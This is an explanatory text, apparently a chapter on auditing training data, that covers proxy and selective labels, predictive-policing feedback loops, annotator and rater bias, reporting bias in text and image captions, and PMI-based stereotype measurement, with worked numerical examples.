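The tool was fair when judged against its own label, cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse test results for diabetes, blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

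The gap came from the label, which was the cost of care. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, but the researchers point to other barriers, including transport, work, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore score Black patients lower than equally ill white patients, even if race is not one of its inputs.

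Obermeyer and colleagues report two results that are easy to confuse. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Separately, they trained three new models on the same kind of inputs with different labels and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

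| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share, a large effect but much smaller than the simulated one. All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so ordinary accuracy figures would not have shown that the choice of label mattered.

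The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. With the same inputs and training process, a new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors' judgement had corrected much less. At the hospital, 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if staff had picked at random among people with similar scores.

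The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition counts only if a doctor has diagnosed it. The Black patients had fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9), so they may have had more undiagnosed illness, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one. Even a model trained on this better label could overlook people who seldom see a doctor.

### More inputs can make a bad label worse

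Developers often give a model every available input, expecting training to give the useless ones little weight. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows why this can fail when the label is a proxy. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed district. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer. If the district has little influence on behaviour, that person is more likely than the other to be arrested again but less likely to commit another crime. Including the district as an input therefore improves the model's predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

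Their rule is to leave out a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, it rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. The feature's link to the true outcome is usually unknown, so applying the rule takes some knowledge of how the records were created.

They tried the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They compared two models that predicted cost, one with 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and one with only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

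### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have long measured things they can't observe directly, such as poverty or intelligence. They call such a thing a construct, and they test a measure of it for reliability (whether it gives similar answers to similar inputs) and validity (whether the answers are right). *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies these methods to software.

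A score of teacher effectiveness based on pupils' test results is an example of an unreliable measure. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

Validity has several parts, and the cost label fails three of them. Costs reflect access to care as well as illness, so the label doesn't match the construct exactly. The label also relates to race differently than illness does, since Black Americans are in worse health on average, yet the tool selected few of them. Finally, it predicts other signs of health differently for different groups. It would still have passed a quick plausibility check, because sicker people do have higher costs.

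A label's agreement with another measure is reassuring only if that measure is sound. COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Jacobs and Wallach point out that its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that use arrests. The agreement would hide the tools' shared errors, since all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count false arrests.

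### Labels that exist only for some people

Repayment records exist only for applicants a lender approved. Researchers call such labels selective labels. Suppose 500 people from the north of a city and 500 from the south apply to a bank, and 400 in each group would repay, but the bank is much stricter with northerners.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Would repay | 400 | 400 |
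| Approved | 100 | 300 |
| Approved and repaid | 95 | 270 |
| Repayment rate in the bank's records | 95% | 90% |
| Rate if every rejected applicant counts as a default | 19% | 54% |
| True rate | 80% | 80% |

Northerners look slightly safer in the records because the bank approved only the most promising of them. If every rejected applicant is counted as a default, northerners look far riskier. Neither method gives the true rate, and the two rank the groups in opposite order. The records show only that between 19% of northerners (if no rejected applicant would have repaid) and 99% (if all of them would have) are good borrowers.

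*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) finds that when some outcomes are missing, nobody can determine a model's average error, or the gaps between groups that depend on the true outcome, without further assumptions. Lenders commonly use "reject inference", which predicts the missing outcomes with a model trained on approved applicants. Like many methods for correcting surveys, this fails if selection depended on anything unrecorded, such as a loan officer's impression from an interview.

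Some gaps between groups can be measured without the missing labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a lender can compare approval rates directly. Here the rates are 20% and 60%, and that difference should make a reviewer suspicious of any repayment figures.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that reweighting the data often can't help either. If the bank rejects every applicant of a certain kind, there are no labelled examples of that kind to give more weight to. The paper proposes filling in some of the missing labels using cases on which experts consistently agree. That seems reasonable when the experts are usually right, but it would preserve any prejudice they all share.

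Decision-makers who disagree can be more useful. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one official may refuse a person whom another would have accepted. Suppose the bank assigns northerners to loan officers at random, and a lenient officer approves 450 out of 500, of whom 370 repay. The true repayment rate for this group must then be between 74% and 84%, which is much narrower than 19% to 99%. A bank could also approve a few applicants at random to learn whether they repay, though it would have to accept some losses.

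Retraining on new records doesn't solve the problem if the model's output determines who gets a label. In a small example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), every model under consideration accepts only one kind of person, and everyone it accepts has a good outcome. The next round of data therefore contains no evidence about anyone else. The same thing can happen in hiring. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) had outcomes only for people the firm had interviewed. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found other cases in medical testing, child welfare, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.

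### The policing feedback loop

Police records over-represent heavily patrolled streets, and the error can grow if software uses those records to plan patrols. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied this using drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but in 2010 police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

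They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large seller of prediction software, on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have sent extra patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. In a further simulation, they assumed officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them. Once those extra crimes entered the data, the algorithm gave an increasingly high probability that most crime was in the places it had already picked.

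*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the feedback loop using an urn of red and black balls. Each day, someone draws a ball and puts it back. If the ball is red, the only police officer goes to area A, and if it is black, the officer goes to area B. If the officer finds a crime, someone adds another ball of that colour. Crimes in the other area go undiscovered, so they add no balls.

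Suppose an officer's daily chance of finding a crime is 10% in A and 11% in B. A sensible allocation would send 52% of patrols to B. In the model, B's share approaches 100%, because each discovery in B makes the next visit there more likely and the small difference compounds. If the two rates are equal, the final split is random and depends on the balls in the urn at the start, so old records can influence patrols indefinitely.

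Crimes that residents report reduce the effect, because those reports come in regardless of where officers patrol. Of the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols. When the simulation used only crimes that officers discovered, it sent every patrol there. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight and the reports reflect the true crime rates, the paper's formula gives about 60%. That error is modest, but residents don't report crime equally everywhere.

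The proposed fix is to ignore some of the crimes officers discover. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes officers find there and only 10% of those they find in B. This restored roughly the right shares in simulations. But it requires accurate patrol records, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail if officers' discoveries don't track the true crime rate.

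PredPol replied that it leaves drug crimes out of its predictions because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. The Markup (2021) notes that the Oakland study didn't use any of the company's actual predictions. Lum answers in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that drug crime was the best test because a health survey offered an independent measure. Lum adds that reported crime has its own gaps and that the feedback simulation doesn't depend on knowing where drug users live.

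The most substantial reply is an experiment reported in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). It ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests roughly doubled inside the algorithm's target areas, but so did recorded crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

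PredPol's founders ran this study, as The Markup points out. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* adds that several people who wrote an earlier, favourable report on the software had a financial stake in the company. The randomised trial is still good evidence that the software's maps didn't make arrests more unequal than analysts' maps did. But the analysts may have relied on the same distorted records, and Brantingham and colleagues say the trial can't show whether arrests were biased in both conditions. They are also pessimistic about using the method for arrests or for crimes where officers have more discretion (drug offences are an obvious example), so the two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested.

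### Annotators' own assumptions

Some labels, such as whether a comment is rude, cannot be checked against a later event. Instead, a team shows the comment to several people, called annotators or raters, and records their judgments. These judgments depend partly on what the annotators know about the speaker and what they consider normal.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that tweets in the African American English dialect were more likely than others to be labeled "toxic" in widely used datasets. Models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. When the researchers told some annotators the likely dialect or race of each tweet's author, those annotators were less likely to call the same tweets offensive. The instructions and context given to annotators therefore affect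 the labels, and a reviewer should ask to see them.

A later study by Sap and others, *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked raters about their beliefs. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Hiring more raters with the same outlook would make such labels more consistent but not fairer.

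Newer datasets keep these differences visible. DICES, which Google researchers and others published in 2023, has safety ratings of chatbot conversations from a large and varied pool of people. In one set of 350 conversations, more than 100 people rated each conversation, which is enough to see whether, say, younger and older raters disagree about a particular one. The usual three or five ratings are too few for that.

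### Whose preferences tune a chatbot

Chatbot developers use ratings too. After pretraining, they show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A reward model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices, usually with the formula

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Further training then adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers. If the reward model has no information about who is asking, it has to learn one ranking for everybody.

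Suppose 70% of people in group A and 10% in group B prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one. If 80% of the raters are from A and the rest are from B, 58% of all choices favour the blunt answer, so it gets the higher score. If half the raters are from each group, only 40% favour it, and the gentle answer wins. The mix of raters therefore determines how the chatbot speaks to everyone, even though no rater made a mistake in either case.

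OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes about 40 contractors who wrote and ranked answers. They agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons, and OpenAI acknowledged that they didn't represent everyone who would use the model. The company's instructions and choice of prompts also shaped the data. PRISM, a 2024 project, recorded the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries, along with details about each person, so others can test how much the choice of raters matters.

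A rater's preference is also a proxy for whether an answer is true and helpful, which is what developers want. A rater who can't check a medical claim may choose the answer that sounds more confident.

Another language model increasingly does the rating. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the tests of reliability and validity to such judges. They need both, because a model may give the same verdict every time and still systematically favour long answers. Repeating the judgement would not reveal this error, and neither would asking a second model trained on similar data. The reviewer should find out which model assigned the labels, what instructions it had, and how often it agreed with people from each relevant group.

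### Checking the labels

The most informative check is to compare the label with a second measure, separately for each group. The health service could have specialists examine 200 patients from each group whose images were labelled "do not refer". If 10 of the patients from A and 30 of those from B turn out to need a referral, the label was wrong for 5% of the sample from A and 15% of the sample from B. The Wilson intervals are about 3% to 9% and 11% to 21%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The service should also check a sample of "refer" images, in case doctors referred patients from one group unnecessarily.

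The specialists must not see the original label, and they should base their judgement on better evidence, such as a biopsy. If a good measure is too expensive to collect for the whole dataset, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small part. If no good measure is available, they suggest simulating the true outcome under several plausible assumptions to see whether the conclusions change.

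For labels from annotators, the reviewer should also measure agreement by group. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call 20% of posts toxic. They would agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of posts by chance. If they agree on 90% of posts in standard English, κ is 0.69. If they agree on 76% of posts in a minority dialect, κ is 0.25. When the dialect makes up a tenth of the data, the overall κ is 0.64, which looks acceptable but hides the low agreement on the dialect. The comparison should cover groups of raters as well as groups of authors, because people from one background may agree closely with one another but hardly at all with everyone else.

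High agreement between raters doesn't prove that the labels are valid, since raters can share a mistake. Low agreement can mean careless work, unclear instructions or a real difference of opinion. Showing raters a few items twice helps tell these causes apart. A rater who contradicts their own earlier answers is probably guessing, while two raters who each give consistent but opposite answers have a real disagreement.

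Teams usually settle disagreements between raters by majority vote and throw the individual ratings away. For example, 80% of people in group B might find a post insulting, compared with 20% of everyone else. If five raters judge each such post independently and one of them is from B, the majority will call only 15% of the posts insulting, which is lower than the rate for either group. The average rating would be 32%, and the individual ratings would show which raters disagreed.

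Keeping the ratings also leaves more options for training. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), Aida Davani and colleagues trained models to predict each annotator's answer separately. These models did as well as or better than models trained on the majority label across seven tasks. The team can then decide openly whose judgement should count for a particular use. It should store the raters' backgrounds separately, like other group labels.

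### The objection that no label is unbiased

Some people argue that this search can't succeed because every label reflects somebody's choices. Jacobs and Wallach largely agree that labels reflect choices, but they treat validity as a matter of degree. They also note that people understand ideas such as fairness in conflicting ways, so no single measure can capture every meaning.

Some labels are better than others, even if none is perfect. The hospital models had the same inputs and similar accuracy but different labels, and the share of Black patients among the patients they selected ranged from 14.1% to 26.7%. It was possible to see that cost was a poor measure for finding the sickest patients without having a perfect measure of health.

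The stronger version of the objection is that the sickest patients might not be the right target. A programme meant purely to save money could reasonably select people by future cost, and the cost label would then be accurate for its purpose. A second dataset can't settle who the right target is, so the health service has to write down what "needs a specialist" means before it tests its labels. It might mean having a serious disease now, or being likely to benefit from an early appointment. A patient with a serious but untreatable disease could meet the first definition but not the second.

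## Checking what people leave out when they write and describe

A language model can learn from web text without annotators, but the writers of that text seldom mentioned what their readers already knew. A model that learns from how often things are mentioned can therefore get a distorted picture of the world, even if every sentence in the corpus is true.

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how common something is and how often people write about it. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Were late" appeared 15 times as often as "were on time". Software that extracted general facts from text recorded that people have eyes about 935,000 times, but that they have a spleen only about 1,600 times.

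Official crash statistics make it possible to estimate the size of the distortion here. The last column gives the number of mentions per crash.

| Vehicle | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Mentions in the web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

A plane crash produced about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. These ratios are rough, since the text also mentions crashes from other years and countries.

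The term "reporting bias" has two other common meanings in medicine. Epidemiologists use it when people conceal or selectively reveal facts about themselves, such as how much they smoke. People who review medical research use it when scientists publish their positive results but not their other results. Both involve withholding information that readers would want. Writers who don't mention breathing aren't doing that, so honesty and full publication wouldn't fix the problem.

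### The arithmetic of omission

The mechanism is a multiplication:

frequency in text ∝ frequency in the world × chance of being mentioned

(The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".) Suppose 95% of bananas are yellow and 5% are green, and that writers mention the colour of 1% of yellow bananas and 40% of green ones. Out of 10,000 bananas, 95 get a mention as yellow and 200 as green, so the share of colour mentions that say "green" is

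200 ÷ (200 + 95) ≈ 68%

More data of the same kind would leave the 68% unchanged, as with the doctors who photographed worrying cases more often. Anyone who knew both mention rates could divide them out, but for most facts nobody has measured those rates.

Real text is even more lopsided than the invented case. *The World of an Octopus* (2021), by Cory Paik and colleagues, found that "green banana" appears over four times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books.

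Gordon and Van Durme draw partly on the philosopher Paul Grice to explain the differences in mention rates. Grice argued in 1975 that people in conversation follow unspoken rules, or maxims. They give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), say only what they have evidence for (quality), stay relevant (relation) and avoid obscurity (manner). Saying "a yellow banana" usually breaks the maxim of quantity.

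Whether people mention something depends on how much they care about it as well as how unusual it is. A scratch on someone's left arm is unusual but trivial, so nobody reports it. People also report some unsurprising things because they care about them. An article on a forest fire, for example, will give the number of homes destroyed but probably not the number of chipmunks killed. Reporting rates also vary by genre, with sports pages over-reporting matches and crime pages over-reporting crime.

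Text can still imply facts that its writers leave out. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Gordon and Van Durme suggested extracting knowledge from sentences like these. A model trained on enough text might pick up such clues without anyone designing a method for it.

### Whether language models recover the unsaid

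The first tests were discouraging. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) used American statistics to estimate how often people do various things in a lifetime. They compared these frequencies with word counts and the probabilities that three models gave each verb after prompts such as "The person is". The distance from the estimated frequencies, on a standard measure where 0 is a perfect match, was 2.94 for the word counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models were closer to reality than the counts for some everyday actions, such as eating and blinking, but they exaggerated rare events even more than the text did.

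The exaggerations seemed to depend on the training data. BERT was trained partly on Wikipedia, which has many biographies of dead people, and it overestimated how often people die. RoBERTa was trained on text from the web, and it overestimated how often people are murdered or arrested.

*The World of an Octopus* reached a similar conclusion about colour. It collected people's judgements of the colours of 521 common objects and found that language models' answers matched the text more closely than they matched those judgements, although training on images as well as text helped.

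The colour result did not hold for larger models. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on GPT-3 and PaLM in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* For the 198 objects with one typical colour, choosing the colour mentioned most often in Google Books was right 43.9% of the time, and GPT-2 was right 40.4% of the time. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 82.3% and the largest PaLM 80.8%. As PaLM grew, its answers moved closer to human judgement and slightly further from the word counts.

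Liu and colleagues add that the large models may have memorised longer passages that state an object's usual colour. If so, the models still depend on someone having stated that colour, which is more likely for bananas than for an obscure machine part.

Typical colours are a fairly easy case. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that language models could tell possible events from impossible ones, but that this ability broke down when the possible events were atypical and related words gave no clue. Work cited in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) found that text-only models matched people's ratings of words less well on sensory and motor features than on others. These results predate the current generation of models, so they are more useful for choosing what to test than for predicting how current models will score.

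A model's word probabilities can also be a poor guide to how often events happen, however good the model is. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that a model answering a question gives high probability to words that make a good response, and these probabilities need not match real frequencies. A chatbot could therefore give "murdered" a high probability in a story even if it would correctly answer, when asked, that murder is rare.

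### Four kinds of information missing from captions

Models that handle images learn largely from captions, and a caption's reader can see the picture. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, used Grice's maxims to predict what caption writers would omit:

- **Position.** People write "a cat and a dog". Writing "a cat left of a dog" would give the cat undue importance, and it isn't clear whose left is meant.
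- **Time.** Under a picture of a boy throwing a ball, nobody adds that the ball will fall afterwards.
- **Number.** "A group of cats" takes less effort than "six cats", and few readers care about the difference.
- **Negation.** Nobody writes "there are no parrots" under a picture of a cat and a dog.

The researchers then searched four collections of captioned images for keywords such as "left of", "before", "six" and "not". Many matches were irrelevant, like "right of way" and "jeans under $25", so for each kind of information in each collection, they checked 100 matches by hand to see whether the caption expressed that information and the image showed it. The estimates below are the share of captions with a match multiplied by the share of checked matches that were genuine.

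| Collection | Source of the text | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | Image descriptions on websites | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO | Paid annotators | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | Largely GPT-4 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo training data | Annotators and older research datasets | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

In LAION-2B, 0.3% of captions contained a position keyword, and roughly a third of those matches were genuine. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of the captions. Colour is also easier to learn from few examples, because black shoes and a black horse share a visible feature, while photos captioned "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike.

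In LAION-2B, which has about two billion captions, 0.1% is still around two million. The true share of captions that express any position must be higher than 0.1%, because the search covered only "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of". Hand-checking removes false matches but can't add captions that say "behind" or "next to".

Captions written by a model also contained the model's own errors. In LLaVA's data, about half of the number keywords were not genuine matches, and many of the false matches overall were GPT-4's mistakes, such as a wrong count or "left" instead of "right".

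### The tests and the effect of scale

Kamath and colleagues adapted four existing tests to see whether models had learned these skills anyway. The models had to identify how two household objects were placed (412 images), count between 2 and 10 objects (507), pick the attribute an object did not have (800), and determine whether a scene came before or after an event (200). People scored about 100% on all four.

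| Model | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 11% | 25% | 50% |
| OpenCLIP, largest version | 28.4% | 59.0% | 12.7% | 52.0% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 90.9% | 22.2% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

OpenCLIP did worse than guessing on negation because it ignored the word "not". Given a picture of a red car, it would score "a car that is not red" higher than "a car that is not blue", because the first caption mentions red.

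The researchers also compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP, which differed in model size, number of captions (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion) and length of training. More computing did not improve the scores on position or time, and it barely helped with negation, where the error rate stayed around 87%. It improved the scores on number, but matching human scores would have taken several orders of magnitude more computing. Adding captions translated from other languages improved only the negation score, and only slightly, though the team tried this with just one small model.

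OpenCLIP's training method probably contributes to this. The model learns by matching each image to its own caption among many others, and it can usually do that by recognizing the main objects. The paper notes that the model can ignore "left of" even in the captions that include it. A flat curve for OpenCLIP is therefore weak evidence about models that learn in other ways.

### How current commercial models do

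The commercial models in that comparison all date from 2024, and some were already close to human performance on position. *FlowBench* (2026) asked questions such as which object is closer to another. GPT-6 Astra got 94.2% right and Claude Fable 5.1 got 89.5%. People got 87.2%, but they answered a different subset of the questions. On *CueClash* (2026), which tests spatial relations that a flat picture can make misleading, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 86%. It scored 96% when it was also given the objects' coordinates, so most of its mistakes seem to come from misreading the picture rather than misunderstanding the words.

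Counting is still hard for many models. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models at low reasoning effort. On photographs of 2 to 10 objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 92% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 74% and Grok 4.5 59%. On photographs of 8 to 80 objects, the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was right only 52% of the time, although it made no mistakes counting up to 60 black dots on a white background. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed the same 61.8% of counting questions on every attempt. That figure is from before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra.

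Captions mention number more often than the other three kinds of information, yet current models seem to have more trouble with number than with position, which fits poorly with a simple link between what captions mention and what models can do. Perception is probably part of the problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which tested models on tasks that people find easy, traced 73% of their wrong answers to visual perception and found that extra reasoning hardly helped on the visual tasks.

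Most evidence on negation comes from older or smaller models. *HANCLIP* (2026) improved three relatives of CLIP on multiple-choice questions with negated captions, but only to between 36% and 41%. *Evaluating and Enhancing Negation Comprehension in Remote Sensing MLLMs* (2026) cites an earlier test in which 20 popular models did significantly worse when a question contained a negation. Neither result shows how well the newest commercial models would handle negation.

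So the paper's title is too strong as a general statement about AI, at least for position. The claim that scale alone isn't enough may still be right, because companies rarely disclose their training data and may have paid for the descriptions that web captions lack. *FlowBench* says its results can't separate the effect of scale from that of data. A team training its own model on scraped captions should expect results closer to OpenCLIP's than to GPT-6 Astra's.

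### Asking annotators for what they omit

Kamath and colleagues tested whether people would supply the missing information if asked. They paid people to caption 100 COCO images under four sets of instructions. The table shows how many of each 100 captions expressed each kind of information.

| Instructions | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO's | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5's (ask for positions and counts) | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
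| PixMo's (ask for positions and counts) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| New ones (ask for all four) | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

The images were the same, so the instructions explain the differences. Annotators described negation and time when asked to, so these were not simply too hard to put into words. The benefit hardly extended to anything the instructions left out. COCO's annotators were instructed not to describe what might have happened in the past or future, so that omission was partly a design decision.

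Longer captions can still leave out some kinds of information. When people had to write at least 50 words per caption under COCO's instructions, they mentioned position and number about twice as often, but none of the 50 captions used negation or mentioned time.

It is less clear how much the new instructions would improve a model. The team lacked the resources to build a large dataset with them, so it trained LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share that the new instructions had elicited. Accuracy on the 507-image counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data, a difference of about 19 images. The counting examples came from an existing set of questions and answers, so the experiment tested the effect of more counting data, not of captions written to the new instructions. The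 team acknowledges that it did not run a large-scale test and that its scaling trends might change in much larger models.

### How omission distorts the picture of people

Writers treat some characteristics of people as the default and mention only the exceptions. In Gordon and Van Durme's example, people write about "a man with one leg" but not "a man with two legs". The same can happen with gender, ethnicity or disability.

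Suppose 10% of nurses are men, and writers specify the gender of 30% of male nurses and 2% of female ones. Of every 1,000 nurses, 30 then appear as "a male nurse" and 18 as "a female nurse". A reviewer who counted only these phrases would find that 63% describe men and conclude that most nurses in the text were men. Most of the pronouns, however, would refer to women, because a writer who needs "he" or "she" uses one whether or not the nurse's gender is surprising.

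This also makes captions a poor source for counting groups. If captioners write "a man" for men from the majority and "a Black man" for others, a keyword search for racial terms will find almost nobody from the majority. Counting people in a random sample of the images avoids the problem.

In news and crime coverage, the chance that an event is reported and the person's group named is the chance that a newspaper covers the event multiplied by the chance that the article names the group. Suppose groups A and B are equally large and commit equally many offences, and a newspaper covers one in ten of each group's offences. If it names the group in 5% of its stories about A and 50% of those about B, it will name B ten times as often as A, and 91% of the stories that name a group will name B. Even if every story is accurate, a model can learn this association between B and crime as a stereotype.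 The gap would be larger if the newspaper also covered B's offences more often.

In clinical notes, the danger is treating a missing entry as "no". For example, if 20% of patients smoke in both group A and group B, doctors might record smoking for 90% of the smokers in A but only 45% of those in B, perhaps because B's appointments are shorter. Smoking rates would then appear to be 18% in A and 9% in B. Some patients will also have hidden their smoking, which is reporting bias in the epidemiologist's sense and adds to the undercount.

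Doctors are trained to note when a symptom is absent if its presence would change the diagnosis. But a doctor is more likely to write "no chest pain" after considering a heart problem. A model might therefore learn to predict heart disease from the phrase, because the phrase reflects the doctor's suspicion.

### Running the check

Suppose the health service wants to train a model on the notes that came with its 10,000 skin images. It could proceed like this:

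1. **List what a reader would take for granted.** For each thing the model must be able to do, someone writes down the facts it needs and marks those that a doctor looking at the picture would find too obvious to mention. These might include the number of marks on the skin, their position, whether they have changed, and which symptoms are absent. A person from outside the field is useful here, because experts tend to overlook what they all know.
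2. **Count it.** The team searches for keywords for each fact, including the ordinary value as well as the unusual one ("unchanged" as well as "growing"). It does this separately for each clinic and patient group, since mention rates may differ between them.
3. **Inspect a sample.** Reading 100 matches shows how many are genuine. The team should also read some notes without a match, to find wording that the search missed. If 4% of notes match and 70 of 100 matches are genuine, the first estimate is 2.8%. If 6 of 200 unmatched notes give the number of marks in other words, that adds 3% of the remaining 96%, and the estimate doubles to about 5.7%. The team can then look at a sample of pictures. If half show several marks, and nearly all the notes that give a number belong to those pictures, doctors mentioned the number in only about one such case in nine.
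4. **Ask for it explicitly.** Each missing fact needs its own question, because a request for one kind rarely brings in another. A form with "yes", "no" and "not asked" separates a real negative from silence. A trial on 100 pictures, with the answers checked against the images, would show whether the wording works before the service pays for thousands. People can describe old pictures again, but nobody can recover whether a patient had a fever that day unless someone wrote it down.

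Not every omission needs to be corrected. Gordon and Van Durme point out that software for analysing sentences needs data on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow", not on how often cats meow. Similarly, a model that writes captions for the public probably shouldn't mention that an image contains no parrots.

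## Measuring stereotypes in the data and tracing them into models

Captions and articles that omit the obvious also link groups of people to jobs, traits and events. A reviewer can look for these links before training by counting how often they occur. It is harder to show that a link in the data caused the matching link in a model, and researchers still disagree about how much of a model's bias comes from its data.

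### Pointwise mutual information

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 captioned images. The word "nurse" appears in 200 captions, 4,000 images show women, and 160 images do both. If the word had nothing to do with gender, 40% of the 200 nurse images would show women, which is 80. The real number is twice that. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) expresses this ratio as a number of doublings:

PMI(nurse, woman) = log₂ [P(nurse and woman) ÷ (P(nurse) × P(woman))] = log₂ [0.016 ÷ (0.02 × 0.4)] = log₂ 2 = 1

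A score of 0 means that two things appear together as often as chance predicts, and a negative score means that they appear together less often. If the other 6,000 images all show men, 40 of them show nurses. Chance predicts 120, so the PMI for men is log₂(1/3), or about −1.6.

The highest possible score is lower for larger groups. If all 200 nurses were women, the PMI would be log₂(200/80), or about 1.3, because women are in 40% of the images. For a group that appears in 1% of images, the maximum is about 6.6. This makes it hard to compare scores between large and small groups.

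Rare words also get unreliable scores. If "milliner" appears in two captions and both images show women, its PMI is 1.3, higher than the score for "nurse". But the 95% Wilson interval for the share of women with "milliner" is 34% to 100%, which includes the 40% expected by chance. The interval for "nurse" is 74% to 85%. A reviewer should set a minimum count and report the share and its interval next to the PMI. Choosing the words in advance, based on the model's intended use, also reduces false alarms.

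Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two terms occur together in a dataset with how often they would by chance, so it doesn't measure whether the data matches the real world. For example, if 90% of real nurses are women, a dataset in which women make up a smaller share of nurses understates the link, even if the PMI between "woman" and "nurse" is positive.

### Association tests on word embeddings

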